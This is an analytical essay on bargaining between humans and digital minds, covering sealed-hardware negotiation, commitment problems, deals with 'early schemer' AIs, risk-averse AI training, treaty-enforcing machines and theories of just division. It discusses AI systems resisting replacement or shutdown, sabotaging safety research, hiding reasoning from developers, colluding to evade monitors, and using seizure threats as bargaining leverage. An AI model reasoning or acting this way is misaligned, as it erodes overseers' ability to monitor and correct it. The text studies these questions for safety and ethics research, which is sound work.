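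In an earlier example, the digital side's chance of winning a war was either 0.9 or 0.5, fighting cost each side 0.05, and no procedure that relied on reports could rule out war. Once the devices have verified the digital side's strength, an equal split of the savings from peace gives humans 0.1 against a strong digital side and 0.5 against a weak one. In both cases, each side gets 0.05 more than it would by fighting.

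The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each side's commitments are binding, and the other side's device can read them.
- Neither side can fake the facts it discloses.
- Both sides start with the same estimates of how likely each possible secret is.
- They can coordinate using a shared source of randomness.
- They have settled on the same target agreement.

If the devices are programs that simulate each other, they must also be unable to tell when they are in a simulation. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and present the result as an ideal for bargaining without a trusted third party.

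Showing the code could itself reveal the secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest putting copies of the AI agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other completely but report only what their devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Humans cannot copy themselves into such a box, so they would have to send an AI delegate they trusted.

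### Safeguards for the side that can be read

A digital mind could deliberate where the human negotiators could not see its thinking. Humans could also limit how many times they rehearse the negotiation, or both sides could let a trusted mediator read them and propose a division. The digital side could also prove only part of what it knows. For example, it could show that its reservation value is below 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.75, between 0.75 and 0.875, and so on. Humans would then do best to offer the top of the range it showed, because any lower offer would risk losing more than it saved.

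The table compares these arrangements in the example with one final offer, except that the mediator splits the surplus equally.

| Arrangement | Average human gain | Average digital gain | Talks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deliberation | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| One rehearsal | 0.33 | 0.11 | 67% |
| Digital side proves a range | 0.33 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Mediator reads both sides | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
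| Humans read everything | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |

When the digital side proves that its reservation value lies within a range, humans gain as much as they do from one rehearsal, and no talks fail. But *From Design to Disclosure* warns that the ability to prove things can harm the side that has it. If humans responded to any range by assuming the lowest value in it, the digital side would have to reveal its exact reservation value and would gain nothing.

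Limits on rehearsal and protections for private deliberation are both hard to enforce when the owner of the hardware can run copies in secret. A mediator avoids this problem only with independent access to the facts, and both sides have to trust the mediator not to favour one of them or pass on their secrets.

Sealed hardware could reduce the need for trust. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes negotiating inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs there. Suppose a digital mind has designed a drug that is worth 1 with a human laboratory's help and 0.4 without it. If it shows the laboratory the design, the laboratory can copy it and pay nothing, so the digital mind keeps it secret and gets 0.4. In the sealed environment, AI agents for both sides can examine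 the design and agree on a price. If they do not agree, the environment deletes everything they disclosed. The Nash solution gives the digital mind 0.7 and the laboratory 0.3.

This works because AI agents, unlike humans, can commit to forgetting what they have learned, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall*. But they also list attacks that extract secrets from sealed hardware, for example by measuring how long its operations take. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that if a secret is valuable enough, the companies that run the hardware would profit from breaking in despite the risk of punishment. They propose raising this limit by dividing the secret among several companies, so that no single one could read it. This would protect a digital mind less well if all the companies were on the human side.

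Deletion also cannot hide the fact that the talks failed. If a digital side refuses 0.5, humans learn that its reservation value is higher.

A digital mind also needs to know whether the hardware is sealed. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer a buyer's questions about an invention and scored how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.30 when told in the prompt that their environment was not secure, and 0.45 when told that it was secure. A tool that appeared to confirm the security raised the average only to 0.47, and three models revealed less. When the tool reported that the check had failed, every model revealed less, and the average fell to 0.09.

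None of these conversations took place in sealed hardware, so humans could have obtained secrets from some models just by telling them they were safe. The models also had no inventions of their own to lose, and a digital mind with more at stake might be more careful.

### Privacy and human oversight

Humans also read digital minds to prevent sabotage, so complete privacy during negotiations would be dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman argue that misaligned or criminal AIs may need close surveillance. They describe an inspector that would allow some surveillance and some privacy, because it would forget everything except whether a crime is taking place. They add that its source code could be public, so that both sides could check how it worked.

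No rule can completely separate safety from bargaining, because a plan to seize the power station is both a danger and a source of bargaining power. If humans discovered the plan and blocked it, the digital minds' fallback would drop from 6 units to 2, and their share under an equal split of the surplus would drop from 9 to 5. A workable rule would let inspectors report planned attacks but not the least a digital mind would accept or its lawful alternatives to a deal. Safety staff could then read its reasoning without passing those facts to the negotiators.

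Such a rule would also help humans. A digital mind that lost its whole gain from a deal whenever it wrote down its reservation value would have a reason to stop writing honest reasoning. In exchange for better terms, humans would then lose one of their best ways of detecting sabotage.

Letting digital minds read each other creates a different danger, because it could help them collude. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma could learn about their opponents. More transparency allowed more cooperation, both in equilibrium and when successful programs spread through a population. They use cooperation as a model of collusion, such as when two AIs are supposed to report each other's misconduct but both stay silent. A sealed negotiation would be an ideal place for AI agents to collude, since it would delete the evidence. Humans who sent an AI delegate into one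 would need an inspector inside that could report collusion without revealing either side's secrets.

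## Keeping an agreement while power shifts

A digital side that gained hardware and ability every year could sincerely offer humans half of all resources. But humans would know that once it was much stronger, it could renegotiate for better terms. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides agree about the facts and prefer a deal to a conflict, but the side that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal later. Fearon argues that the declining side may then do best to fight while it still can, even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

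### Why the declining side may act first

Suppose humans and a digital side together produce one unit of resources a year for eleven years. A conflict in the first year would leave each side with 0.4 units a year from then on and destroy the other 0.2. New hardware comes into service after the first year, and a conflict from that point would leave humans with 0.05 units a year and the digital side with 0.75. Neither side discounts the future.

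An equal split throughout would give each side 5.5 units, while fighting at once would give each 4.4. But from the second year, the digital side can secure 0.75 a year by fighting, so humans cannot count on more than 0.25. Even if the digital side handed over all of the first year's output, humans could expect at most 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5 units. That is less than the 4.4 they would get by fighting at once, so they fight in the first year, and both sides end up with less than under an equal split.

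*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails if, from one period to the next, the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than the surplus from peace. Here that amount grows by 3.1 units, from 4.4 to 7.5, while the surplus is only 2.2.

The shift would do less damage if it mattered for a shorter time. If only one year remained after the shift, humans would get 0.8 units in total by fighting at the start, and the digital side could match this by giving them 0.75 in the first year and 0.05 in the second. With these numbers, no believable offer can prevent a conflict once the later period lasts more than four years.

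A slower shift would also help. If the human fallback fell evenly from 0.4 to 0.05 over the ten years, humans could take 85% of the output in the first year and seven percentage points less each year after that, ending with 15%. They would get 5.5 units in total, and neither side would ever gain by fighting. A digital side might therefore benefit from slowing its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit its new sources of strength, because doing so may prevent an attack.

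Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. The Soviet Union then went to war with Finland. Powell explains that a series of concessions need not end in war if each one changes the odds of victory only slightly, but a single concession that changes them a lot, such as giving up a mountain pass, can lead to war. Humans might therefore agree to hand over data centres one at a time but refuse to give up the only factory that could make new chips.

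A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect, because a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to attack first. Suppose either side would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.35 if the other did, and fighting would do each side harm equal to losing 0.1 of the resources. Each side would then need at least 0.55 of the resources to prefer waiting, and no division can give both that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day would not make them trust each other, because the one who was shot could not retaliate later.

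### When humans would halt development

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to the decision whether to keep developing AI. Humans and an AI first reach an agreement. Humans can then halt development, which keeps that agreement in force, or let the AI grow more capable and bargain again. They halt if the second agreement would leave them worse off than the first. If they would halt at given levels of AI independence, AI bargaining power and human losses from conflict, they would also halt if any of these were higher, provided the two sides could still reach an agreement.

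In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and resources become about three times as productive in human hands. If the AI does not care about humans, the first agreement gives humans a payoff of about 0.84 and lets the AI produce about 0.76 units towards its goal. If the later AI could keep 90% of its productivity without human help, it would leave humans at most a tenth of the resources. That share would be worth 0.63 to them, which is less than 0.84, so they halt.

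This leaves both sides worse off. If the AI could bind itself in advance to leave humans a fifth of the resources, humans would get 0.86 and the AI would produce 80 units, more than a hundred times what it produces after a halt. Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit this way, humans halt only when no later division would have been better for both sides than halting.

In Mohseni's example, if the AI does not care about humans, halts that waste such an opportunity occur in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power. The share rises to 86% if the AI's care level is 0.8, because a moderately caring AI gives humans a better first agreement, and they then have more to lose by going on. These halts disappear only when the care level exceeds about 0.995.

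Mohseni recommends securing commitments while humans can still halt development, because the terms must themselves be bargained over and will reflect each side's power at the time. This argument depends on humans being able to halt together. If one country stopped and another carried on, the first would lose the benefits of further development without preventing the shift in power.

### Trade instead of one large promise

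In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for promises small enough for a court to enforce. Under present law, a company can replace its AI systems as it likes. It would prefer a system that shares more of its goals, so a system that shares only 40% has a reason to resist being replaced by one that shares 80%, and humans have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma like Koons's arms race, except that each side chooses whether to attack.

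They reject several more obvious remedies. Threatening an AI with penalties would achieve little if it already expected humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would be hard to trust, because humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI grew more capable. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

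Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use for its own goals. Each deal would be small, but either side would give up all future deals if it destroyed the other.

The table illustrates the argument with invented payoffs for one side. Trade adds to the payoff only if both sides stay peaceful.

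| Value of future trade | Both peaceful | Attacks a peaceful side | Stays peaceful but is attacked | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Without trade, a side always does better by attacking. When trade is worth 5, it does better by staying peaceful if it thinks the other side is more than 25% likely to do the same. Trade at this value removes the preference for eliminating a peaceful partner that trapped the gunslingers, but mutual attack remains a risk because a side that expects an attack should still strike.

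The last row shows the proposal's weakness. Mohseni replies that rights to trade keep the peace only while trade is worth more to the AI than defection, and that the gains from trading with humans disappear as the AI stops needing them. In the table, defection becomes the better option when the value of trade falls below 2. If both sides could predict when that would happen, each would have a reason to attack shortly before then, which would give the other a reason to attack even earlier.

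Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value for longer than many people think. Their model, like Goldstein's account of war, leaves out AIs that could defeat humanity without risk. Their proposal is therefore most useful for keeping the peace while humans still have something to sell. It would also make laws about AI conduct easier to enforce, because courts could take property from AIs that owned it.

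### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Humans could also make deals with early AI systems about later ones. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, considers an AI that secretly has goals of its own but has less than a 1% chance of gaining much control over the future. More capable systems will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. The AI and its developers therefore both have an interest in preventing a later system from taking over.

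For example, suppose humans have a 69% chance of keeping control of the future, a later AI has a 30% chance of seizing it, and the early AI has a 1% chance. If the early AI helped humans, their chance would rise to 80% and the later AI's would fall to 20%. In return, humans could promise the early AI 2% of all resources if they kept control. The early AI's expected share would rise from 1% to 1.6%, and humans' would rise from 69% to 78.4%. The deal would still be worthwhile for the early AI if it thought humans were only two-thirds likely to keep their promise.

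In return, the AI could stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws, or show its developers how it had been hiding its reasoning. But here the humans' position improves, because once the AI has revealed its secrets, it has little left to bargain with, and the developers could retrain it without paying. Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle to such deals is that it is hard to make believable promises to AI systems.

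One remedy is to have someone other than the developer hold the money. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of the payment until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend the money on anything harmless.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discusses what Nardo calls Weil's scheme, which relies on particular people to keep a promise to the AI. Nardo now thinks an AI's trust would depend mostly on those people's reputations, and less on legal or cryptographic guarantees. A commenter suggested having an escrow agent hold the money, so that the people judging the AI's conduct would not be tempted to keep it.

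Neither arrangement prevents a company from showing an AI a fake contract. Nardo admits to having no clever solution, but thinks an AI that works freely on the internet would be harder to fool than one whose inputs all pass through the company's filters. That freedom would also make the AI harder to monitor. Another commenter worried that bargaining with AIs would give them new ways to manipulate people, and that researchers might start negotiating on their own.

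Deals that finish quickly need much less trust. For example, a company could pay an AI immediately for reporting a software flaw that engineers could confirm the same day. Redwood Research favours immediate payment where possible, partly to build a record of kept promises. A company also has the authority to pay a few thousand dollars, but not to promise a share of humanity's future. Quick deals cannot cover everything, however, because nobody can confirm within a day that an AI will never attempt a takeover, or that its advice on safety research was honest.

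Honesty policies would help an AI tell real offers, whether quick or long-term, from tests. A company could keep one channel, perhaps marked by a password, free of false offers and still run fictional tests elsewhere. The policy would lose its value after one misuse, and it would not protect the AI if later management abandoned it. But it takes little effort, and a company can adopt it before it has anything important to negotiate.

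### AIs that prefer a small, safe payment

An AI that accepted small payments would not have to trust humans to keep an enormous promise. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

In Forethought's main example, the AI's payoff from wealth of w dollars is

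1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI values a certain $40 at 0.330 and $100 at 0.632, so it values an even chance of $100 at only 0.316. It values no amount of wealth above 1, so ruling the universe is hardly better for it than having $500.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and humans have a 51% chance of paying what they promise. It would cooperate for about $394, which Forethought converts into a wage of about ten cents a day. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would instead want 98% of everything it could seize. The table shows how the smallest offer the AI would accept changes with its beliefs.

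| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Chance that humans pay | Risk-averse AI | AI that values every unit equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of everything |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% of everything |
| 90% | 95% | $294 | 95% of everything |
| 95% | 90% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

As the AI grows stronger, a small payment is therefore still enough to satisfy it until its chance of a successful rebellion exceeds the probability it assigns to humans keeping their promises. After that, no payment is enough. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might reach this point, but hopes that earlier AIs could first help people make later ones safe.

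The AI does not have to be as cautious as in this example. With a payoff that levels off 10,000 times more slowly, it would require about $3.94 million instead of $394, which a company might still find worth paying. But an AI that was too cautious might steal $10 when it was almost certain to succeed, instead of working for a larger but less certain wage.

It is much less clear that training would produce the right attitude to very large stakes. Developers can teach an AI to choose the certain $40, but they cannot offer it a real chance to rule the universe and see what it does. Forethought also warns that outsiders might bribe an AI that accepted small payments, and that training it to be cautious might change its character in unexpected ways. It recommends paying AIs far more than the minimum, partly in case they turn out less cautious than intended and partly because people may owe them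 fair pay. Training an AI this way may also be unfair, because developers would have chosen the diminishing returns that lower its share.

### Machines that enforce treaties

If neither side can bind itself, they could build a machine to enforce their agreement. It might be an AI whose only goal is to carry out the treaty, and which controls enough hardware to punish a breach. This could make promises believable even after one side has become much stronger.

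In the eleven-year example, the digital side could gain up to 0.45 units a year from the second year onward by breaking an equal split, because humans would accept 0.05 units rather than fight. To deter breaches, an enforcer that detected nine in ten of them would have to take at least half a unit a year from the offender. A deposit could not easily replace the enforcer, because the digital side would have to deposit 4.5 units to cover ten years of possible gains, and the first year produces only one unit.

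Humans would have to trust a machine that the digital side might understand better. They could reduce this disadvantage by building it early, from a design that people had already studied. They could also keep its task narrow, because checking that humans received half of the electricity is much easier than judging whether they were living well. Humans could test copies of the machine on staged breaches and pay AIs from competing developers for each loophole they found. Where the digital side could prove a safety property mathematically, humans could check the proof with a simple program even if they could not have found it themselves.

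None of these tests would be conclusive. The competing AIs might collude, and a proof about the machine's code would not show that its sensors were reliable or that the code was running. Both sides would therefore need access to the hardware, and neither should be able to change the program alone. Even a joint-consent rule could fail, because the stronger side could threaten humans into agreeing to a change.

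The enforcer's power would also have to grow with that of the parties. A treaty could give it a fixed share of all new hardware, but an enforcer able to overpower the digital minds could probably overpower humans too. Mohseni argues that binding institutions therefore move the question of alignment to the enforcer. If the enforcer is another AI, its goals matter. Humans could instead rely on a constraint inside the digital minds themselves, but they would need to know that it will survive each new version.

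## Whether a bargain that reflects power can be just

A treaty can last for centuries and still be unjust. If one side accepted its terms only because the other could have destroyed it, many people would call the treaty prudent but unfair. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether power can ever make terms fair, and if not, why not.

### Two musicians and a threat

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined two neighbours who want an arbitrator to divide the evenings between them, Luke to play classical piano and Matthew to play jazz trumpet. Matthew would rather they both played at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Because of this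 difference, Braithwaite awarded Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

The method extends a scheme by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. As Suppes (1958) explains in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, the arbitrator first works out how far ahead one man would be if each tried only to do better than the other. The arbitrator then recommends the best arrangement that keeps the gap the same. The coco value relies on the same comparison. These invented payoffs show how it works:

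| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 6 | 2 |
| Matthew plays alone | 2 | 6 |
| Neither plays | 1 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1 |

Each man improves his position relative to the other by playing, whatever the other does. If they fought, both would therefore play, and Matthew would be one point ahead. Giving Matthew five evenings in eight preserves that lead, with an average of 4.5 to Luke's 3.5. Neither man wants an evening of noise, since each would rather listen to the other play alone. Matthew gets more evenings only because the noise would bother him less.

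The comparison requires a common unit for the two men's payoffs. Braithwaite proposed one and defended it mainly with the geometry of a parabola. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that a geometric argument would persuade the neighbours to accept the award.

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, raised a more basic objection. If Matthew is a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas, Braithwaite's method lets Matthew play as often as he likes. Changing Matthew's payoffs in the table to 6 whenever he plays and 0 whenever he does not gives the same result. Rawls concluded that "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." His criticism does not apply to forecasts of a bargain, because he did not object to using game theory to describe how rational egoists behave.

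### Why threats might not count

Rawls's view of the musicians is easier to agree with than to explain. Wages, rents and trade treaties all depend partly on what each side could do without the other, and few people consider all of them unjust. A long tradition, from Thomas Hobbes to Gauthier, also treats morality as a set of rules that benefits everyone who follows it. A strong party might not benefit from rules that ignored what it could get by itself. Anyone who believes both that justice benefits everyone and that it ignores bargaining power has to explain how both can be true.

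Rawls's explanation relies on how people would choose principles. Before anyone makes a complaint, each person proposes principles for judging complaints, knowing that they will apply to everyone else's complaints too and will bind the proposer later, in circumstances nobody can foresee. Rawls compares this to designing an arrangement in which your enemy will assign you a place. Matthew would hesitate to propose that evenings should go to whoever minds noise less, because his next neighbour might be a drummer.

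The political philosopher Brian Barry described the underlying disagreement as one between two ideas of justice. In justice as mutual advantage, fair terms are those that self-interested parties would accept given what each could get without an agreement, so bargaining power affects what is fair. Justice as impartiality excludes the influence of power by requiring terms that people could reasonably accept whatever position they occupied. Rawls's theory has elements of both, since his parties look after their own interests under a procedure that stops them from using their particular advantages.

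Barry also found an argument in Rawls's work that does not depend on ignorance about the future. *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen 2011) sets it out in two stages. People should start with equal shares, because differences in talent are morally arbitrary. They should then move to an unequal division if everyone gains from it, choosing the most equal of the efficient divisions that meet this condition. The result is Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities in income and wealth only if they do as much as possible for the least advantaged.

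The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought the two stages contradict each other, because the reasons for starting from equality are also reasons against leaving it. For example, a digital mind might work at full speed only in return for extra processors. It did nothing to deserve its speed, yet would get a larger share because of it. Fisher and McClennen reply that it would be irrational to keep equal shares when everyone could have more. They add that the parties should reach the new division through rational cooperation, not by using their threat advantage.

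### What starting from equality settles

In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) examines Rawls's later view that cooperation is reciprocal when everyone gains compared with an equal division. Measuring gains from the existing distribution would be unfair if past injustice had made some people's bargaining positions stronger. But Otsuka shows that measuring them from equality still leaves much of the division undecided.

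Suppose digital minds produce more when they keep more of what they make, and a government can choose among three tax systems:

| Tax system | Humans | Digital minds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Moderate taxes | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Low taxes | 6 | 13 | 19 |

The difference principle selects moderate taxes because they are best for humans, the worse-off side. Its main rival maximizes the average as long as nobody falls below a social minimum, so it selects low taxes if the minimum is 6 or less. Both tax systems leave everyone better off than equal shares would.

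Rawls argued for the difference principle by imagining the parties starting at equality and gradually moving to less equal divisions. Everyone gains at each step until they reach moderate taxes, and after that, the better-off side can gain only at the expense of the worse-off side. Otsuka objects that nothing requires the parties to consider the tax rates in that order. They could compare equal shares directly with low taxes, and both would gain from choosing low taxes. Moving from low to moderate taxes would then take something away from the digital minds, who are the better-off side.

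An equal benchmark therefore excludes threats, but the parties still need a rule for dividing the gains. If they start from equal shares, the Nash solution is low taxes, because the product of the gains is larger (2 × 9 rather than 3 × 5), while the egalitarian solution is moderate taxes. Otsuka defends the difference principle on different grounds, based on how much better or worse off particular individuals could have been.

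### The case for counting power

Terms that ignore power may not last. If an arbitrator at the power station insisted on 7 units for the town and 5 for the digital minds, the digital minds might refuse and seize the station, which would get them 6 units and could ruin the town. Both sides would keep an agreement to take 6 each, since neither would do better by fighting.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that powerful agents with good alternatives might have no reason to cooperate under methods that give every agent's preferences equal weight. Such methods could also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. Weights based on a hypothetical bargain would give the powerful a reason to take part and would limit the claims of super-beneficiaries, which could otherwise take almost everything.

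Shulman and Bostrom's worry about "might makes right" still applies. This approach also gives no guidance to a powerful party that wants to help the vulnerable regardless of what they could demand. On some contractarian theories, humans would be entitled to a very large share while they were much stronger than digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone tempted by this conclusion to remember that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

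The danger of refusal gives the town a reason to offer the digital minds 6 units, but not the 9 they would get if seizure were the disagreement point.

### Parties with no power

If justice depends on mutual advantage, a party that can neither help nor harm the others has no claim of justice on them. In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them or make them feel the effects of resentment. He thought humans would have to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply between them.

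Some digital minds could have no bargaining power. Suppose a company can produce 10 units with or without an old model, and the model can neither leave nor resist. There is no surplus to divide, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give the model nothing. Humans would be in the same position if AI no longer needed their work and they could not damage it.

Nussbaum (2005), in *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality*, argues that power determines who takes part before any bargaining begins, because a contract for mutual advantage makes sense only between parties of roughly equal power. The objection also applies to Rawls's theory. His 1958 account assumes that the parties are equal enough in power and ability that none can dominate the others. His procedure prevents the stronger parties from exploiting their advantages, but it does not explain why they should admit someone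 they do not need.

Defenders of mutual advantage can best respond as Hume did, by saying that justice may be only one part of morality and that kindness can protect those whom justice leaves out. The strong can also bring their sympathies into the bargain, as a town would if it valued the welfare of an old model and demanded electricity for it. This would help many powerless minds, but only as long as someone stronger cared about them. If that concern faded, they would lose their protection without anyone having broken an agreement with them.

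Nussbaum prefers to start with what people need to live a fully human life, and to base cooperation on fellowship as well as advantage. She traces this approach to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who derived people's entitlements from human dignity and sociability. Extending it to digital minds would require an account of what a decent life is for them, which is difficult when nobody knows whether they are conscious. But it would allow a mind to have a claim whether or not it was dangerous or useful.

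Giving digital minds a seat in the talks may not be enough either. Rawls applied his theory to international relations by imagining that a representative of each nation agrees to principles without knowing how powerful the nation is. Nussbaum points out that someone who represents an unjust state may not represent the women or minorities it excludes. A company that negotiated for the digital minds it owned would have a similar conflict of interest. It might win more electricity for the digital side while leaving its own models no better off.

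### Weakness that the other side caused

A party should not profit from a weakness it deliberately created in the other. If a company trained a digital mind to depend on its servers and then used that dependence to demand better terms, the mind could reasonably complain. Otsuka reads Rawls as sharing this concern about how bargaining positions came about, and Gauthier's proviso would also remove some of the company's gains.

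The company could answer that it restricted the mind to protect people. Humans have good reasons to keep an off switch and control of the hardware, even if this leaves the mind with a poor fallback. The company could also point out that the mind was never independent, so there is no earlier position to restore.

This answer may justify the restrictions, but it does not justify using them to get better terms. In the running example, humans get 48% of the resources if each side can use its own quarter without an agreement. If humans could also delete the digital side, their share would rise to 59%. They could keep this power for safety and still accept 48%. A company that refused to do so would find it harder to argue that it wanted the power only for safety.

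The calculation has to leave out what an unrestricted mind could seize. Otherwise humans would get only 17%, and the bargain would reward the digital side for the danger that the restrictions were meant to prevent. Someone must also estimate what the mind could have achieved peacefully without the restrictions. This should be an outsider, because a company has a reason to keep the estimate low.

### Minds designed to accept little

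People who create a digital mind may be able to choose what it wants. Suppose a company designs one that has no use for more than 1% of the resources. The Nash solution gives humans the other 99%. Nobody has threatened or deceived the mind, and it gets everything it wants. If consent were enough to make a division just, a company could justify almost any division by creating minds that would accept it.

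Rawls's complaint about the musicians applies here too, because Braithwaite took their preferences as given. That simplification is reasonable when neither party chose the other's preferences, but much less so when one party designed the other's.

Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. They suggest that a large majority of happy digital minds with this motivation could help keep a compromise stable. They compare protecting humans in this way to protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, which is commonly considered permissible.

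They answer the objection that nobody should engineer a human child this way by saying that digital minds may differ from children in two respects. Parents have a natural default, which is to leave their child's genes alone, but programmers may have to choose some preferences whatever they do. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the designed one and feel guilty or frustrated as a result, whereas designers might be able to give a digital mind more unified preferences.

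These replies show that creating a mind with modest wants need not be wrong, but not that the mind's consent makes the terms fair. Consent is normally some evidence that an agreement is good for a person, because that person could have refused. If the company would have adjusted the design until the mind accepted, its acceptance is no such evidence. The terms then need another justification, such as evidence that the mind's life goes well or that an independent designer would have chosen the same preferences.

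Wanting little also differs from being trained to ask for little. The mind in the example has no use for a larger share, so the division does not frustrate it. Another mind might want half of the resources but have been trained never to ask for more than 1%. Both would sign the same contract, but the second would get only a fiftieth of what it wanted.

### When the weaker side becomes the stronger

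A rule that favours whoever has more power would favour humans today and might favour digital minds later. Humans who consider the rule fair now would have no principled objection to it then.

Suppose the stronger side always gets 80% of the resources. With the payoffs from the running example, humans get 0.89 when they are stronger and 0.45 when they are weaker. Equal shares would always give them 0.71, so they do better with equal shares unless they expect to be stronger more than about 58% of the time.

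One objection is that a digital side that expected to keep growing stronger would not see equal shares as a good deal. In the example, it benefits from equal shares only if it expects to be the weaker side more than half the time. Both sides would choose equal shares out of self-interest only if they expected humans to be stronger between 50% and 58% of the time. The commitment problem would also remain, since a promise made now might not bind the digital side later.

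Rawls's test does not depend on such forecasts. If an enemy were going to assign the roles, each side would have to plan for being the weaker one, and both would prefer equal shares. Each side judges the rule without assuming it will be the stronger one, so even a side that was sure to win could apply the test. Binmore (2007) argues that people following ordinary fairness norms already reach the agreement they would make if they did not know their own roles. If so, the test is familiar to humans, though a digital mind might have no inclination to apply it.

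A role-reversal test does not always protect humans. Suppose there are 99 digital minds for every human, and the person choosing the rules has an equal chance of being any one of these humans or digital minds. That person would care mostly about how digital minds fared, and might leave humans very little. If an enemy assigned the role instead, the person would pay much more attention to the worst position. The result therefore depends on how the test assigns roles, and people have to settle that before they can use the test.

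### Truces and just settlements

In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) considers agreements that end a conflict on morally troubling terms, and admits he has no general way to judge them. In one example, Rich and Poor can share $1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away. Poor needs the money and accepts.

Whether this negotiation succeeded depends on the standard used to judge it. The table includes the Nash solution for the case where Rich already has $1 million, Poor has $100, and each person's payoff is the logarithm of their wealth.

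| Standard | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Any agreement that both accept | $900 | $100 |
| Nash solution | $658 | $342 |
| Equal shares | $500 | $500 |
| Shares according to need | $50 | $950 |

The Nash solution gives Poor more than Rich offered, but Poor, who needs the money more, still gets the smaller share. Luban notes that Nash called his solution a fair bargain, although the status quo it starts from need not be fair.

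A truce differs from a just settlement in how each side could defend the terms. Rawls writes that people in a fair arrangement can face one another openly and support their positions with principles that everyone can accept. Without such principles, their relations will seem to them "founded to some extent on force". If the digital minds could defend their 9 units only by pointing out that they could have seized the station, the agreement would be a truce.

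An unfair truce can still be worth keeping, because a town with 3 units under a harsh agreement is better off than a town with none, and breaking the agreement could hurt the people it already treats unfairly. But the town can keep its promise without conceding that the terms are right, and it can press for better ones.

Luban worries that private settlements make this harder, because a party that settles gives up the chance to argue its case in public. An environmental group might accept partial protection for a forest rather than risk losing everything in court, and then nobody hears its argument that the whole forest deserved protection. A treaty between humans and digital minds could therefore record what each side believes it is owed, so that nobody later mistakes a concession made under pressure for agreement.

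Some compromises fall between a truce and a just settlement. Luban imagines a country in which half the people think income should depend on need and the other half think it should depend on work. They agree to pay people according to their work but guarantee everyone's basic needs. Everyone has a good reason to accept this principle, though nobody believes it is the correct one. Humans and digital minds might make a similar compromise if humans believed in equal shares and digital minds believed that resources should go wherever they do the most good. The two sides could guarantee humans a comfortable minimum and leave the rest to the digital minds. Each side would have given something up for the sake of agreeing, so the agreement would not rest only on fear.

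### Power within moral limits

One intermediate view lets power influence a bargain within certain limits. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* takes this approach in its account of what AI systems should aim for. Under its account, everyone must do better than they would with their best alternative, and the agreement must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. Within those limits, the Nash product can measure how much the parties benefit.

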